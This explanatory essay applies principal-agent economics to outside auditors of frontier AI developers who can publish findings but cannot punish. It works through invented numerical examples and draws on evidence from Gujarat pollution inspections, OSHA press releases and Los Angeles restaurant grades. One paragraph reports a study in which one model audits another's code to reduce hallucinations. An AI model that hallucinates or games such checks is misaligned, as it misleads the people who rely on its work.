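# Auditing AI developers without the power to punish: what principal-agent models predict and what the evidence shows

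## What is an auditor who can report but not punish?

Outside organisations now examine the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the moment. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, check whether safeguards hold, review the companies' own risk assessments and, in a few cases since the autumn of 2026, work inside the company. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. If METR finds a problem, it can publish its findings, but it can't fine the developer or stop a release.

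Economists have studied auditors for decades, mostly in settings where somebody hires the auditor and then acts on the findings. Their models are a natural source of predictions about METR and its peers, but they fit AI badly in one important respect.

Much of this work would not meet the definition of an audit that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They reserve the term for rigorous third-party checks of a developer's safety claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that such auditing did not yet exist as of December 2025, although they counted METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The economic models require only that an auditor be a third party that gathers information about someone and reports it.

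### The developer as agent

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do something well but can't see everything the agent sees or does. For example, a homeowner doesn't know how carefully a roofer laid the felt under the tiles, and the first leak may come in five years or never.

Here the agent is the AI developer. The principal is anyone who wants safe conduct and could act on news of unsafe conduct, such as a regulator, customers, investors, or the public.

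Part of the problem is hidden action, which for a developer means how much care it took, such as whether it tested the model for six weeks or two days and whether anyone read the monitoring system's alerts. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) lays out the standard set-up, in which the agent chooses a level of effort that the principal can't observe. The agent likes income and dislikes effort. Everyone sees the outcome, and more effort makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. This makes it hard to judge care by outcomes, because a careless developer can go a year without an accident and a careful one can still have one. When harms are rare and very large, a principal can learn almost nothing from the outcome until it is too late for the information to be useful.

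The other part is hidden information, meaning what the developer knows about its models and outsiders don't, such as internal test results, incident logs and details of unreleased models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says one aim of giving evaluators access is to narrow the gap between what they understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic also explains that it won't publish everything because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't close the gap by reading what is public. Most evaluators couldn't close it either at the end of 2025, because they had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues.

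In the textbook principal-agent model, the agent has information that the principal lacks, but an AI developer may lack it too. Brundage and colleagues give two separate reasons to distrust self-assessment: companies have bad incentives and a limited ability to understand the risks of what they build. Only the incentive problem is a principal-agent problem. An auditor who finds a flaw that nobody at the company knew about is helping the company, which may fix it without being threatened. So when a developer repairs something after an outside report, the repair alone doesn't show that the report exerted any pressure.

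### Adding an auditor

Tirole's model places a supervisor between a principal and an agent. His examples of supervisors include a foreman between a manager and a worker, a maître d' between a restaurant owner and a waiter, and an auditor whom a bank sends into a firm. Only the agent produces anything. The supervisor's job is to learn something about the agent that the principal doesn't know and report it. The principal pays both under contracts that can depend on the outcome and the report.

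If the principal can observe every payment, he can get the truth by paying the supervisor a flat wage. A supervisor who earns the same whatever the report contains has no reason to lie, so the principal can write the agent's contract as though he had watched the work himself. Tirole is mainly interested in what happens when the agent can secretly pay the supervisor, a problem that becomes pressing once the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. His basic model also takes the supervisor's effort as given, so the principal doesn't have to motivate the supervisor to investigate.

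In this set-up the supervisor only reports, and the principal rewards or penalises. Tirole allows one variant in which the supervisor pays the agent, as a contractor pays a subcontractor, but the money still comes from the principal under a contract that the principal signed. He shows that the two arrangements are equivalent as long as the principal can observe transfers between the supervisor and the agent.

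Much of the auditor's effect depends on the contract, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example follows the version of the model in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga 1999) where the agent's secret is its cost. A buyer wants one unit of something worth 20 to it. The supplier's cost is either 10 or 6, with equal odds, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer does best to offer 10, since the supplier would refuse an offer of 6 half the time. A low-cost supplier then keeps the extra 4.

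An auditor now enters the example. When the supplier is cheap, the auditor finds proof of it half the time. The buyer pays 6 when there is proof and 10 when there isn't. Proof turns up in a quarter of all cases and saves 4 each time, so the average bill falls from 10 to 9, ignoring the auditor's fee and assuming nobody bribes anybody. If the price is instead fixed at 10 and the buyer can't change it, the average bill returns to 10, even though the auditor's reports are just as accurate.

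### Who holds the contract?

So who is in the buyer's position when METR reports on Anthropic? Often nobody is.

The public bears much of the risk but has no contract with the developer. Customers have contracts, but only for a service, and if they dislike an audit report, their main option is to leave. Investors have more leverage, though they want a return, and that interest only sometimes aligns with safe conduct.

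At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check its safety controls. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is not a law, and it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

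Within a company, the board can act as the principal because it can dismiss the chief executive. The three-party structure is then complete, with the auditor between the directors and the managers. For anyone outside, however, the agent is the whole company, including its directors, so a report to the board only moves from one part of the agent to another.

A bad report can still harm the developer, because customers leave, prosecutors sue, engineers resign and legislators consider new laws. But usually nobody has committed in advance to a particular response to a particular finding, so the developer and the auditor both have to guess how much harm a bad report would do. Whether that guess changes the developer's behaviour depends on how the expected harm compares with what the developer gains by being careless.

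### Three kinds of auditor

People usually classify audits by who conducts them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain that a company conducts a first-party audit on itself, a business partner conducts a second-party audit to check that the company is keeping to a contract, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. They argue that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company picks the auditor, pays it and decides what it may look at, and little happens afterwards.

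For the question of punishment it is more useful to sort auditors by what follows a bad finding.

A report-only auditor can publish its findings or pass them to others, but has no further powers. METR's position at Anthropic is an example. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If METR concludes that a model is riskier than Anthropic believes, it can publish that conclusion, but no rule determines what happens next.

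Some auditors can't punish either, but the law attaches a sanction to what they report. In many American states, a private garage tests a car's exhaust. The mechanic can't fine the owner, but the state won't register a car that fails. Financial auditing is loosely similar. Private firms examine the accounts, while public authorities set the rules and enforce them. Brundage and colleagues would like AI to copy this division of labour.

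Some bodies both assess a company's product and act on what they find. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews the evidence on a high-risk medical device and decides whether the maker may sell it.

Most evaluators of AI companies in 2026 are report-only auditors, and some cannot even report freely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes a contract under which the evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. The companies also choose who reviews them. METR's terms are among the better ones.

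Auditors in other fields usually have some way to influence an organisation's conduct besides publicity. Raji and colleagues compare thirteen audit schemes, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and mark twelve as giving the auditor power to recommend or make changes at the audited organisation. They mark only four as requiring public disclosure of the results. Perhaps that should be five, since they leave financial audits unmarked but mention elsewhere that anyone can look up those audit reports in the US securities regulator's database.

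Publishing a damning report may in effect punish a developer, for example if it loses a large customer as a result. But the auditor doesn't choose the size of the loss, can't promise it in advance, and can't call it off if the developer reforms. The same report might cost the developer anything from nothing to a billion dollars, depending on whether politicians are paying attention that month.

### Terms and symbols

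Economists distinguish hard information from soft. An auditor can hide hard information but can't forge it. In Baliga's model, a supervisor with proof can show it or hide it, and one without proof has nothing to show. A transcript of a model breaking into a computer system is close to hard information if it has enough detail for another tester to repeat the break-in. Soft information is the auditor's word, which the auditor can invent. Baliga cites an example from Dalton's 1959 study of a chemical plant, where the solution in a series of vats was about three times the intended strength and flowing at twice the intended rate. The chemists took samples every day at the regular times and recorded that everything met the laboratory ideal.

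Much of the important information about an AI developer is soft, such as a judgement that its safety team lacks the standing to delay a launch. Redaction can also turn hard information into soft information. If the company removes the evidence from a report but leaves the conclusion, readers have to take the auditor's word for it, even though the auditor has seen proof.

Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, in which the auditor softens or withholds a finding in return for something of value. Tirole expected most such favours to be non-monetary, and for an AI evaluator the natural ones would be continued access or the next contract. Capture is a drift in the auditor's outlook towards the interests of the firm it audits. It can happen without any agreement, because the auditor spends time with the firm's staff and comes to see their problems as they do.

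Commitment is the ability to bind oneself in advance to carry out an audit or act on a report, even when doing so is no longer in one's interest. Suppose a regulator threatens to block any model that fails an audit. When a model fails, hospitals are already using it and the developer promises that the next version will be better. Blocking the model now seems to do only harm. If the developer foresaw that the regulator would reason this way, the threat never deterred it.

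Five symbols recur in the worked examples.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| B | Gain from cutting corners | What the developer saves or earns by taking less care, for instance by launching a month sooner |
| L | Outside reaction | What the developer loses when others act on a bad report, through fines, lost sales, lawsuits or departures |
| d | Detection rate | The chance that an auditor who looks reports a problem when there is one |
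| f | False-alarm rate | The chance that an auditor who looks reports a problem when there is none |
| k | Cost of looking | The staff time, computing and expertise that an audit costs the auditor |

B, L and k are amounts of money, while d and f are probabilities. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.1, an auditor will on average report a problem with 60 of every 100 careless releases and, wrongly, with 10 of every 100 careful ones. If d and f were equal, a bad report would carry no information about whether the release was careless.

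An auditor's access should raise or lower d. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If she is right about what those conversations reveal, the assessors will miss problems that an auditor with more access would catch.

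The cost of auditing, k, is substantial, and nobody has settled who should pay it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

The worked examples use invented values for all five of these symbols to show how the parts of an argument fit together. The values are not estimates for any real company.

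## Why would a developer change its behaviour because of a report?

Suppose an honest auditor examines every release a developer makes and publishes the result. The auditor needs no persuading to do this work and can't be bribed. Real evaluators aren't like this, but if reports don't change a developer's behaviour under these conditions, they are unlikely to do so under worse ones.

A developer might respond because it fears what readers of the report will do. It might also respond because the auditor has told it something it wanted to know anyway.

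### Fear of the reaction

Before each release the developer either takes care or cuts corners. If it cuts corners, it gains B, but with probability d the auditor reports a problem and the developer then loses L. On average it ends up with B − d × L. A careful developer forgoes B, and it still loses f × L on average, because the auditor sometimes raises a false alarm and outsiders can't tell a false alarm from a real one. Being careful is the better choice only if

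(d − f) × L ≥ B

The gap between d and f matters here, rather than d alone, because the developer faces the false alarms however well it behaves.

Suppose cutting corners saves the developer $40 million, and the auditor flags half of careless releases and a tenth of careful ones. Carelessness then raises the chance of a bad report from 0.1 to 0.5. If a bad report costs the developer $150 million, carelessness adds 0.4 × $150 million = $60 million to its expected losses, which is more than it saves, so the developer takes care. If a bad report costs only $60 million, carelessness adds $24 million and the developer cuts corners. The developer breaks even when a bad report costs $100 million.

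The table adds some variations, with B at 40 throughout and amounts in millions of dollars.

| Case | d | f | L | (d − f) × L | Does the developer take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly reaction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 150 | 60 | Yes |
| Mild reaction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 24 | No |
| Mild reaction, perfect auditor | 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Costly reaction, more false alarms | 0.5 | 0.3 | 150 | 30 | No |
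| No reaction, perfect auditor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A better auditor can make up for a mild reaction to a bad report, but only to a point. Since d − f can't be more than 1, L has to be at least as large as B. If cutting corners saves a developer $40 million and a bad report costs it at most $30 million, the developer gains by cutting corners even if the auditor is perfect.

When L is zero, a report does the developer no harm, however accurate it is. Wider access for evaluators mainly raises d, so it increases deterrence only if somebody reacts to what they find, and the increase is larger when the reaction is stronger.

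*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) models a similar situation, with a regulator in place of the auditor. A firm such as a lender trains and uses an algorithm, and the regulator can decide which algorithms are allowed and sanction the firm for using any other. Without regulation, the firm picks the algorithm with the highest expected profit. If someone could inspect the algorithm as closely as the regulator can, but could only publish what they saw, the firm would still pick that algorithm, because its profits would be unchanged unless readers reacted.

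L also has to be the loss the developer expects, which may be much smaller than the loss it would suffer if everyone who could react did. Suppose a full reaction would cost the developer $150 million, but it thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone will act. It then counts L as $60 million and cuts corners.

### Where the condition comes from

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off by doing so than by spending their time and resources on something else. If an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing F, the offender's expected utility is

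p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

If the offender cares only about the average amount of money, this reduces to Y − p × F, which has the same form as the careless developer's B − d × L. Becker leaves false alarms out of the formula, though he notes that one could add the costs of arrests and trials that don't end in conviction.

Becker mainly asked how a government should set p and F. Raising p requires more police and judges, while raising F costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. If offenders care only about their average payoff, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that a government should catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily.

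An auditor that can only report, such as METR, can't make up for a low detection rate by making a bad report more damaging to Anthropic, because it doesn't control how much damage the report does. It can only try to find more of the real problems and raise fewer false alarms.

A developer's response also depends on its attitude to risk. By Becker's account, offenders who dislike risk respond more to a heavier punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and offenders who like risk do the opposite. The reaction to an AI audit is also uncertain. Suppose a bad report costs the developer nothing nine times in ten and $1 billion the tenth time. The average cost is $100 million, which is just enough to make a developer that considers only averages take care in the example above. A cautious board would worry more than that, while managers who like risk, or who expect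 to have left by the time things go wrong, would worry less.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Becker's condition to the training of AI models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its answers. In their theory, the solver's incentive to behave well is the chance of an audit times the difference between the reward and the penalty, minus what it gains by misbehaving. Their system kept adjusting the rewards as the two models adapted, and it produced 52% fewer hallucinations in code than their best baselines. But they could choose the penalties because they were training the models, and nobody outside an AI company can set L for the company in that way.

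### When is another signal worth having?

An economist might object that information about an agent is always useful, citing a well-known theorem from Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979).

Holmström uses the standard model, in which the principal can't see the agent's effort and pays according to the outcome. He asks when it would help to base pay on a second signal as well, and concludes that "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative", meaning that it reveals something about the agent's effort that the outcome doesn't. Both sides can then be better off under a contract that uses the signal, however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use.

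One of Holmström's examples is a repairman who earns more the longer a machine keeps running. The machine can also stop because of a part he has no control over. If the owner can tell which part failed, she can pay him more when the failure was outside his control, and get the same effort from him for less money. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives an example of a useless signal. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then make the householder pay a fixed amount towards any loss, whatever its size, because the size contains no further information about the precautions.

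Audits of AI developers easily count as informative on this definition. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.1, a bad report is five times as likely after careless work as after careful work, and a clean report is 1.8 times as likely after careful work as after careless work. A principal who could write the contract would pay less after a bad report and more after a clean one. In the running example, a buyer could raise the price by $10 million and deduct $100 million after a bad report. A careful developer would lose an average of $10 million to false alarms, which the higher price would offset. A careless developer would lose an average of $50 million and recover only $10 million through the higher price, a net loss equal to the $40 million it saved.

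However, Holmström assumes that the principal and the agent both observe the signal, can make the pay depend on it, and agree on the terms before the agent acts. He also warns that an informative signal may not improve matters if the parties have limited themselves in advance to certain kinds of contract. The extreme case is a contract that can't depend on the signal, and the public, which has no contract, is in much the same position.

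Later theorists have worried about a different assumption, a mathematical shortcut in the original proof that describes the agent's best choice of effort by looking only at small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* examines this shortcut. For AI audits, the shortcut matters much less than the missing contract.

Outside reactions also don't include the extra $10 million in the buyer's contract. When L is $150 million, a careful developer still loses an average of $15 million per audit to false alarms, and nobody compensates it, so it has a reason to avoid audits if it can.

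### Learning about its own flaws

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly how careful it was. When it doesn't know about a flaw, an audit can change its behaviour by revealing the flaw, even if nobody outside the company reads the report.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If it does, the developer itself will lose $200 million, perhaps in refunds to customers whose files the model deletes. A fix costs $30 million and always works. Without an audit, the expected loss is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million, so the developer doesn't pay for the fix.

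The auditor now tests the model. It reports a problem half the time when there is a flaw and a tenth of the time when there isn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the flaw, and the auditor flags 50 of them. The other 900 are sound, and the auditor flags 90 of those. So 50 of the 140 flagged models, or about 36%, have the flaw. After a report of a problem, the expected loss is about $71 million, and the developer pays for the fix. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw falls to about 6%, the expected loss is about $12 million, and the developer leaves the model alone.

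The developer would pay up to $5.8 million for the audit, even though nearly two-thirds of these fixes go to models that had nothing wrong with them. With the audit, it expects to spend $4.2 million on fixes and lose $10 million to flaws the auditor missed, a total of $14.2 million compared with $20 million without an audit.

A report can change a developer's behaviour without a fine, lawsuit or newspaper story, but only for harm that the developer itself would bear. Suppose an AI system may have a flaw that would help criminals break into other companies' computers, doing $2 billion of damage to those companies but costing the developer only $50 million in lost business. After a bad report, the expected damage to everyone else is over $700 million, but the developer's own expected loss is about $18 million. If a fix costs $30 million, the developer won't make it. If the flaw would cost the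 developer less than $30 million, it wouldn't pay for the fix even if the auditor had proved that the flaw existed.

The developer's loss can include more than money. Executives who would be horrified to have helped the criminals may count some of the victims' losses as their own, and may fix the flaw for that reason. Courts can also make the developer pay for the damage afterwards. But a company can't lose more than it has, so for the very largest harms its own loss will be a small part of the total.

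### Publication can discourage learning

The same report cannot easily both frighten a developer and inform it, because a developer that fears the report has less reason to obtain the information. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) studies firms that can investigate the dangers of their own products. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if firms must disclose it. But firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. Polinsky and Shavell show that this effect could be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

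In the learning example, the audit was worth $5.8 million to the developer, and the auditor flags 14% of models. If a bad report also sets off an outside reaction that costs the developer L, its expected loss from that reaction is 14% of L, even if it then fixes the flaw. Once L is above about $41 million, the developer would rather not have the audit. In the earlier example, the reaction had to reach $100 million to make a developer take care. So with these figures, a developer that had the choice would turn down any audit that outsiders take seriously enough to deter carelessness.

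An auditor who inspects the developer whether or not it agrees avoids part of this problem. But the developer still decides how hard to search for flaws, and it has a reason to run fewer internal tests if the auditor can read and publish the results.

Outsiders could also make repair much more likely by promising to forgive a developer that fixes the flaw promptly. A loss of $60 million was too small to make the developer careful beforehand, because carelessness added only $24 million to its expected losses. Once a bad report is out, however, the developer will spend $30 million on a fix to avoid losing $60 million. But forgiveness weakens deterrence. If a bad report never costs more than a $30 million repair, carelessness adds at most $12 million to the developer's expected losses, against a gain of $40 million. The developer would then fix whatever auditors found and be just as careless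 with its next model.

### Who would actually react?

Brundage and colleagues expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers to rely on audits. Courts and the developer's own staff might also react. But reacting usually means giving something up, and each group has its own interests.

To start with customers, suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers that each pay it $150,000 a year, so L is $150 million if they all leave for a year. Switching to another supplier would cost each customer $100,000, mostly to rewrite and retest software. A careless release would cost a customer $280,000. A customer protecting its own interests will therefore leave if it thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that the release was careless.

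Now suppose most of the harm falls on third parties and a customer's own share is only $50,000. Leaving costs the customer $100,000, so it will stay even if it is certain that the developer was careless. Some customers may want to leave on principle, but each would pay that $100,000 to take only $150,000 away from a developer that saved $40 million by cutting corners. The developer would have to lose $100 million before it changed its behaviour, which means about two-thirds of all its customers would have to leave. Each customer would rather the others left, which is the free-rider problem.

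Customers also need another supplier to switch to. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a rival may have the same flaw or may never have allowed an audit, so customers who switch may be no safer.

Large buyers have less of a free-rider problem, since the developer notices when one leaves. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing, with especially strong ones for areas such as health and defence. A government department can write the consequence of a bad report into the contract before anyone has seen the report, so its position is close to that of Holmström's principal.

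Investors mostly make the same calculation as the developer. If cutting corners gains the company $40 million and adds $24 million to its expected losses, shareholders are $16 million better off. A fall in the share price after a bad report usually reflects the losses investors expect customers, courts and regulators to cause, so treating it as a separate penalty would count those losses twice.

Pollution cases provide some evidence for this. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value. But the losses were about as large as the legal penalties and rose with them. There was little sign that companies lost more value because people no longer wanted to deal with a polluter. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental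 violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases. They found that share prices fell less on average in the recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

Pollution mostly hurts people who aren't the polluter's customers. A developer whose model leaked customers' data would probably lose more business than a polluter does, because those customers would protect themselves by leaving. The pollution results are a better guide to flaws that endanger the general public. For those flaws, they suggest that investors won't add much to whatever incentive the law already provides.

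Insurers are more promising because they can profit by reacting to a report. An insurer covering the $200 million loss in the learning example would need to charge at least $71 million after a bad report and about $12 million after a clean one. It would do this even without caring about safety or coordinating with anyone, because ignoring the reports would lose it money. On the earlier figures, the difference of about $60 million is too small to deter carelessness, but it easily justifies a $30 million repair. However, an insurer has no reason to read the report unless it covers the loss, and some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly, one way or the other, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier companies.

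The threat of a lawsuit is credible because someone who has been hurt and expects to win damages has a good reason to sue. But a lawsuit normally needs a victim and a demonstrable link between the flaw and the injury, so a report of a dangerous flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone may not lead to one. If the flaw later injures someone, the plaintiff can use the report to prove that the company knew about the danger, which gives a developer some reason to repair what an auditor has found.

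Regulators can impose penalties where a statute allows it, and their threats are easier to believe before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. Gillis and colleagues argue for examining algorithms between training and deployment for related reasons. An inspector can then judge what the firm built rather than results that depend partly on luck, and can do so before any harm occurs.

Staff are perhaps the hardest group to predict. They may hear about a finding before the public does, and if only thirty people know how to train the company's best model, each resignation harms the company. But someone who resigns may have to give up valuable shares, and the obvious new employer is a rival with similar problems. An engineer who is worried about safety might also reasonably decide to stay and fix the flaw.

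### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Even customers with plenty at stake have trouble making a credible threat to leave. If the threat worked perfectly, every developer would be careful, so every bad report would be a false alarm. Customers who understood this would have no reason to leave, and if developers knew that, they would go back to cutting corners.

Holmström points out the same oddity in his lecture. Under the best contract, the principal already knows that the agent worked hard, so he learns nothing from a bad signal. He reduces the agent's pay anyway because the contract requires it. Customers who read a report on a website have no contract that requires them to respond to it.

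The 1,000 customers described earlier leave only if they think the chance of carelessness is at least 36%. If we assume for simplicity that they act together, the only stable outcome is that the developer is careless with one release in ten and the customers leave after two out of three bad reports. At that rate of carelessness, a bad report means a 36% chance that the developer was careless, so the customers are indifferent between leaving and staying. Because they leave only two-thirds of the time, the developer's expected loss from a bad report is $100 million, which makes it indifferent between being careful and being careless.

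In the long run, the developer is therefore careless with at least one release in ten, even if an honest auditor examines every release. The rate is higher when there are few alternative suppliers, because switching costs customers more. If switching costs each customer $233,000 instead of $100,000, customers leave only when they are about 83% sure that the developer was careless, and the developer is careless with half of its releases.

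A binding commitment would remove the problem, and a reputation would reduce it. In a footnote to his 1979 paper, Holmström observes that employers often reward good work based on information that no contract mentions, and keep to these unwritten terms so that they can hire people in future. A government department that buys AI models every year might similarly reject one after a bad report, even if doing so hurts the department, so that developers believe its next threat. A hospital choosing one system for the next ten years has much less reason to do this.

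## Have firms in other industries responded to findings that carried no new penalty?

A report deters carelessness only if outsiders react to it in ways that hurt the developer enough, and nobody has measured that loss for an AI company. Economists have studied similar losses for factories, restaurants and local governments. In each case inspectors found more problems than before, or told more people about them, while the legal penalties stayed the same.

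These studies don't isolate the effect of an auditor that can only report, because governments did the inspecting and someone could still fine, close or prosecute a firm. In *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, Hanna and Oliva (2010) note that inspections without financial consequences might or might not lower emissions. They cite research on education, where much of the effect of programmes that combined monitoring with incentives came from the incentives.

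### More inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and a regulator that can close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install cleaner equipment. But the regulator has too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to test whether more inspections would help. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to receive extra visits, while the other 479 were inspected as before. Each plant in the first group was due one visit at the start of the year and had about a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or roughly three visits a year. The inspectors were the regulator's own staff, unlike the private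 auditors in the team's 2013 experiment in the same state.

The extra visits more than doubled the rate of inspection, and the regulator issued more citations for breaking the limits. Compliance rose only slightly.

The chance of detection, d, went up, but the loss from being caught, L, stayed small for most plants. The regulator kept its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a plant that was moderately over the limit could be cited repeatedly without losing much. Extreme polluters had more to fear, but the regulator was already watching the plants it suspected. When it chose which plants to inspect, it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while it inspected half of all plants less than once a year.

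Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor targeting. They had required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on those visits than on the ones the regulator chose itself. To estimate how much this mattered, they modeled a regulator that picks plants using a rough signal of how much they pollute. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

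An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10 plants out of 100 are extreme polluters, and only those 10 clean up after a visit. Thirty random inspections will reach three of them on average. If the regulator chooses which 30 plants to visit and includes nine of the extreme polluters, three times as many plants clean up. Its guesses needn't be very good, since 21 of the 30 visits still achieve nothing. The real regulator's information was also poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

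An AI auditor has only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, but it can't examine everything inside any of them. If it can read incident logs and talk to staff, it has some idea of where to look. An auditor that runs the same tests on every model is closer to the random inspector. If the company decides what the auditor may test, the auditor could do worse than if it chose at random.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

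The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In May 2009, its headquarters told the regional offices to publicize larger fines by issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 in seven regions or $45,000 in the other three.

The south-eastern office already had a similar rule. In April 2009 the office announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The press release listed hazards such as missing guardrails and suggested that the plant wasn't committed to protecting its workers. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

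Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace that owes $41,000 is probably much like one that owes $39,000, but OSHA is far more likely to publicise the first. OSHA didn't tell the public about the cutoff, so employers had no obvious reason to stay just below it. Johnson then looked at what happened at other nearby workplaces in the same industry, whose managers were likely to see the story.

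After a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector within five kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%. Johnson's 2017 draft cites estimates that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by between 28% and 48%. So employers seem to have reacted more strongly to bad publicity about a neighbour than employers usually do to being inspected themselves.

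According to the published paper, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 draft conservatively estimated 40 or more, so the number depends a good deal on how one converts the effect into inspections. Both estimates are large because a single story reaches many employers. Johnson's 2022 slides show improvements as far as 50 kilometres away, where employers on average improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

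Injuries fell as well. This matters because deaths and serious accidents are much harder to overlook than violations, which are counted only if inspectors choose to write them down.

Employers improved only in places where unions were strong, whether or not their own workplace had a union. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, who might use the publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

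Another possible explanation is that managers read about the fine and decided that OSHA was cracking down. The union result counts against this, since a fear of fines should have affected employers everywhere. But that result isn't conclusive, because a worker's complaint can trigger an inspection, and workers with a strong union may be more willing to complain.

The press releases also announced large fines, so we don't know what effect they would have had without the fines. Johnson cites a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency by Shimshack and Ward (2005), which found that an inspection that led to a fine substantially reduced violations statewide, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

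### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years before most diners could easily see the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within a month the county's supervisors voted for grade cards. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned a restaurant an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. Cities within the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card.

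In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the difference between an A and a B was worth roughly $13,000 in annual sales. The gain in profit would be smaller, since extra meals cost money to make. Still, this is about as close as anyone has come to observing L rise from zero because people could see a finding. Restaurants received their first cards at different times, depending on when an inspector happened to visit, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had a card with those still waiting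 for one.

Average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display their cards. They rose by 3.9% where display was voluntary, although some of those restaurants may have been preparing for it to become compulsory. This evidence is weaker than the revenue evidence. Every restaurant in the county received a card at its next inspection, so the estimate comes mainly from comparing scores before and after. The television exposé had aired only two months before the cards arrived, so it could explain part of the rise.

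Higher scores might also mean that inspectors had become more lenient now that a B cost a restaurant money, so Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check whether kitchens were really cleaner. They found that admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, and customers switching to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain the fall.

Officials and commentators often cited that finding when other places considered grades. Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that it doesn't hold up. They had accepted it until they began planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle.

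Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then dropped across the region. The original analysis used hospital data that began in 1995, too late to show the peak, and compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, most of which had no such outbreak to recover from.

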